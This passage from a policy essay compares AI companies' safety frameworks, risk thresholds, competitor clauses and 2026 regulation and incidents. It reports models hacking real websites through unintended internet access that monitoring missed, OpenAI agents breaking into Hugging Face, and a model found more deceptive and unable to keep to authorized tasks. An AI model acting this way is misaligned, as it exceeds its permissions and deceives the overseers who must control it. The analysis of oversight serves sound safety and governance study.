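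Under this arrangement, the company in the worked example would have to explain why it set its threshold at a gain of one percentage point rather than five, but it would not have to stop just because an estimate rose from 0.09 to 0.11 percent. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) took a compatible view, favouring numerical risk tiers, with systematic qualitative modelling where risks can't be reliably quantified.

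I think the compromise answers the complaint about arbitrary thresholds better than the complaint about discretion.

 A company that works out its own thresholds from its own estimates still makes both judgments itself.

Waiting for better estimates is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose measures that prove unnecessary if they act early, but they may be unprepared when the danger arrives if they wait for strong evidence.

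Advocates of "affirmative safety" deal with this uncertainty by requiring the developer to show that its model is safe enough, usually in a safety case, rather than requiring critics to show that it is dangerous. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that a safety case can use: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

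In Karnofsky's "grey zone", where the evidence is inconclusive, the company has to stop or find another argument. For example, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models would help people make biological weapons, it would have had to show that its new safeguards contained the risk. A safety case also needs a stated limit, because nobody can judge an argument that a system is safe enough without knowing how safe it has to be.

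Anthropic once promised something close to a stated limit on risk. Its earlier policy would have required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced risks to acceptable levels once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Stelling and colleagues complained that Anthropic didn't explain how it would make that case. Williams and Freund note that RSP 3.0 drops the promise, though it recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" when models reach the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

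If nobody knows how to make a convincing case for any advanced model, the rule amounts to a ban. Campos accepted that the standard was hard to meet but did not think this justified lowering it when billions of lives were at stake.

### What the graders found

SaferAI has applied its standard to Anthropic's policy more than once. In October 2024 it criticised RSP 2.0 for replacing precise thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions, which left outsiders to trust the company. In a much broader study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria and published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. They gave a firm promise a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

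Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18. Scores for stating a risk tolerance were especially low, with Meta first at 22 percent and OpenAI second at 16. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't give the probability it would accept. None of the twelve companies combines a probability with a severity, and none sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

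A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 51 percent overall and 75 percent on governance, but only 28 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow good governance from older industries, but that some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. That supports the view that risk estimates are too weak to bind a company. But a company could still state how much risk it will tolerate, even if it needs new methods to check whether it stays within that limit.

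The criteria come from SaferAI's own proposal for risk management, so a company that rejects numerical limits on principle loses marks for it. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. Anthropic's scores are for RSP 2.2, not RSP 3.0.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. They used public evidence and a survey of the companies, with a cutoff of June 3. Five companies appear in both assessments.

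| Company | SaferAI's score for the framework | Index grade for the framework | Index grade overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning their pledges to pause, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change in RSP 3.0 and adopt numerical thresholds tied to risk. Yet the institute gave Anthropic the same overall grade, C+, as in December 2025, when the pause commitment was still in force. The overall grade is therefore a poor guide to which target a company has chosen.

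A company's grade for its framework is also a poor guide to its conduct. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value, so a company could earn full marks for defining a threshold even if it set that threshold far too high. They mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on its test results, although its framework had promised to share such results. They also cite a finding from AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of AI companies, that Grok 4 exceeded the limits on cyber abilities in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published a month after the model's release, no longer contained those limits.

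The index partly reflects companies' conduct. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, for instance, but the institute faulted the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Even so, the experts could see only public information and what the companies chose to tell them.

### Doubts that any company's framework can be enough

Some people who want very low risk don't expect company policies to achieve it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI want governments to halt the race towards superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people.

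The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a related view on December 1, 2026, in response to Amodei's essay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, so making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

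Lifland's group also estimated how much delay some of Amodei's proposals would produce. Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. The group's median estimate is that if developers followed such a rule throughout the period of rapid automation, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Delaying a training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that small voluntary delays would fall far short of the years that Lifland considers necessary.

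He doesn't want to rely on safety cases for the slowdown either. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He expects that people will inevitably disagree over whether a particular model is too risky while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He still thinks governments should be able to block a model, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

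Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. His plan aims for much lower risk than any company's framework does, but it too has an exception in case a rival won't stop.

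## What do other companies, the law and the events of 2026 show?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have frameworks that take account of their rivals, though at different points in the decision.

### Rivals in the other companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A High model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. Its leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group.

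When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it included a competitor clause, which lets a framework's requirements depend on what other developers do. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon drew criticism.

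The last two conditions demand less than they seem to. In the earlier example, a second poorly guarded model raised the total risk from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, and OpenAI could decide that such an increase was not meaningful. Keeping stronger safeguards than a careless rival is also easy. METR's 2023 escape clause would have required a company to tell the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe, whereas OpenAI only has to admit that it has changed its requirements.

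Google DeepMind has no separate clause of this kind, but it may take rivals into account when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April and was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026). The company writes that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. It judges how much a model helps an attacker against a world without generative AI, so its model can count as dangerous whatever rivals have released. But when deciding whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If similar models have few safeguards, it reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. Anthropic ruled out this comparison in 2023.

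Google DeepMind may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. It attaches none of OpenAI's conditions to these comparisons. The newsletter Frontier Risk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new version an improvement but found that it still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

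Meta makes the comparison even earlier. In the version of its framework that METR surveyed in December 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack that could lead to catastrophe. Meta promises to stop development if it can't reduce such a risk. But a model that can do only what a rival's public model already does may never reach that threshold. If two companies used this test and built equally dangerous models, the release of one could keep the other below the threshold.

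Of the four, xAI comes closest to a numerical limit. Its August 2025 framework sets two conditions for releasing a model: it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The first condition looks like an exception to Stelling and colleagues' finding that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse.

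However, neither figure is a risk tolerance. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, and getting an answer isn't the same as having a weapon. The example shows only that a persistent user can have a high chance of getting an answer even when the failure rate on a test is low.

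| Company and version | How rivals affect the decision | What the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | It may adjust its requirements after a rival's unsafe release, on four conditions | "Sufficiently minimized" risk, with no probability |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | It considers other public models when judging the remaining misuse risk | An "acceptable level" of risk, as the company judges it |
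| Meta, as surveyed in December 2025 | A model is critical only if it "uniquely" enables a catastrophic attack | No critical risk that it can't reduce, with no probability |
| xAI (August 2025) | The two numerical limits don't depend on rivals | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered, and dishonesty below 1 in 2 on MASK |

OpenAI's row may soon be out of date, since the company said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework.

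### What governments ask for

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 come close to a limit on absolute risk. Sixteen companies, since joined by four more according to METR, agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Anthropic was one of the original signatories. Its current policy lets it continue partly because its marginal risk is low, which fits the Seoul text only if "intolerable" can depend on what rivals are doing.

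The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. It covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. METR quotes the Code as requiring signatories to define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Otherwise they must reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

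This limits risk, but each company proposes its own limit. Regulators can question the company's reasoning, which makes the Code stronger than a voluntary framework. But the Code sets no common limit on the probability of harm, so two companies could accept different levels of danger. Companies must follow the Act, but they can choose whether to sign the Code. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

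California considered a more direct limit in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a very large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A court could have overruled the company's judgment of what was unreasonable, though the term had no numerical threshold. The bill also required a written safety protocol and yearly independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

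A year later he signed SB 53, which is mainly a transparency law. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties if the company breaks its own framework. The law doesn't limit how much risk a framework may allow, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. SB 53 therefore makes it harder for companies to quietly ignore their promises, but also gives them a reason to promise less.

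Some companies have kept their legal documents separate from their main frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the California act and the European Code. OpenAI (2026) states that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law, but that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. California may therefore be unable to enforce a strict promise in the Preparedness Framework.

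METR (2025) has written a template for companies that need to meet the European and Californian rules, but warns that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could follow the law closely and still fall far short of the standard that Campos and SaferAI have in mind.

### Anthropic's August Risk Report

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the models it had by July 15. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its designers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It described an unreleased "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than its best public model and which staff used heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic was less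 confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment as a chain of claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities to act covertly and that hidden misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophe. This is better than a bare verdict because critics can challenge each step. But Campos's 2023 complaint about the word "unlikely" still applies. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

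Anthropic relies partly on its monitoring to notice if models misbehave, and Mowshowitz attacked this step in particular in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He pointed out that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the risk reports but came to be grateful for them, because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts that it did not have to reveal.

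The most serious disclosure was that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so no record of suspicious requests reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even people seeking to make known weapons. Anthropic concluded that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

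Anthropic later used one of its models to search every message people had sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Constantin reports that Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and that deliberate safety testing accounted for all but 62 of the other 440. These results make widespread abuse unlikely, though the model could have missed some harmful content.

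This episode is a problem for both sides. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and for about nine of the eleven months it was still under the old policy, which firmly promised safeguards. That strict requirement did not ensure that the safeguards were running. But the gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy. A company that judges its own risk can be wrong about its safeguards, and asking it for the greatest achievable risk reduction doesn't solve that problem either.

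### What METR could check

Anthropic had argued in an earlier report, published in February, that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR was more favourable about the August report, but only in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for automated AI research.

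The two findings are compatible, because a threshold that gives early warning should trigger before the risk is high. But they show how much depends on who decides that a model has crossed it, since under an if-then commitment a late decision delays the safeguards. Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather they honoured it anyway, because commitments exist for such cases.

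Outsiders can only partly check METR's judgment. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it freely shared its main conclusions about risk. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

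METR had less access in an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such terms are a weak basis for enforcing a limit, because the company under review controls what the public learns.

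### The models that companies held back

OpenAI provided the first clear test of a pause commitment. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Separately, the company found signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

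OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause development at the Critical level, and Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time it had paused any development over safety. The pause seems to fit that if-then commitment, but the timing suggests that the formal finding didn't trigger it. OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might be at the Critical level. If the two-week pause was over by August 18, it had begun by August 4 at the latest. The break-in and early test results may have mattered more.

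The safeguards still took a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much as the activity it covered. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold and would need stronger protections.

Anthropic did not join the slowdown. It said that no pause on its most capable models was necessary if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had no plans to release Model 2, but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. Withholding Model 2 also does little to reduce the risks of automated research, since Anthropic's staff were already using it.

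More delays followed in the autumn. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. Two days later Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and restricted who could use it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November Anthropic paused general releases and postponed until January a run of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

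Karnofsky can cite Anthropic's delays as evidence that a company can still stop after dropping a promise to do so. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also supports him. Its framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so poor results in alignment tests did not by themselves cross a capability threshold, but the company held the model back anyway. To require that decision, a rule written in 2025 would have had to anticipate the problem.

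Advocates of a limit can reply that the companies chose when to stop and for how long. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic's pretraining delay was about two months at most, and the AI Futures Project's estimate for a six-week delay suggests that Anthropic's would delay dangerous capabilities by only days. Without a stated condition for resuming, outsiders can't tell whether a pause ended because the risk had fallen or because the company was losing too much by waiting. OpenAI's Critical threshold at least let them ask whether the company had kept its promise.

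That advantage may not last, because OpenAI announced in the same August post that it would revise the framework. OpenAI has since moved closer to SaferAI's approach in one respect. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases an aspiration, and without a risk tolerance OpenAI would still decide for itself when the safety argument was good enough.

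These delays make it harder to argue that competition rules out any pause, but they don't test the main argument against a company pausing alone. A few weeks is too short to show whether rivals would gain from a long pause, as Karnofsky fears, or whether a company would give up its position to stay below a limit. The delays may reflect a race to the top, but companies frightened by the same incidents or worried about the same regulators could have acted in much the same way.

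On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. Rules binding every developer would remove the usual reason for a competitor clause, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to allow.
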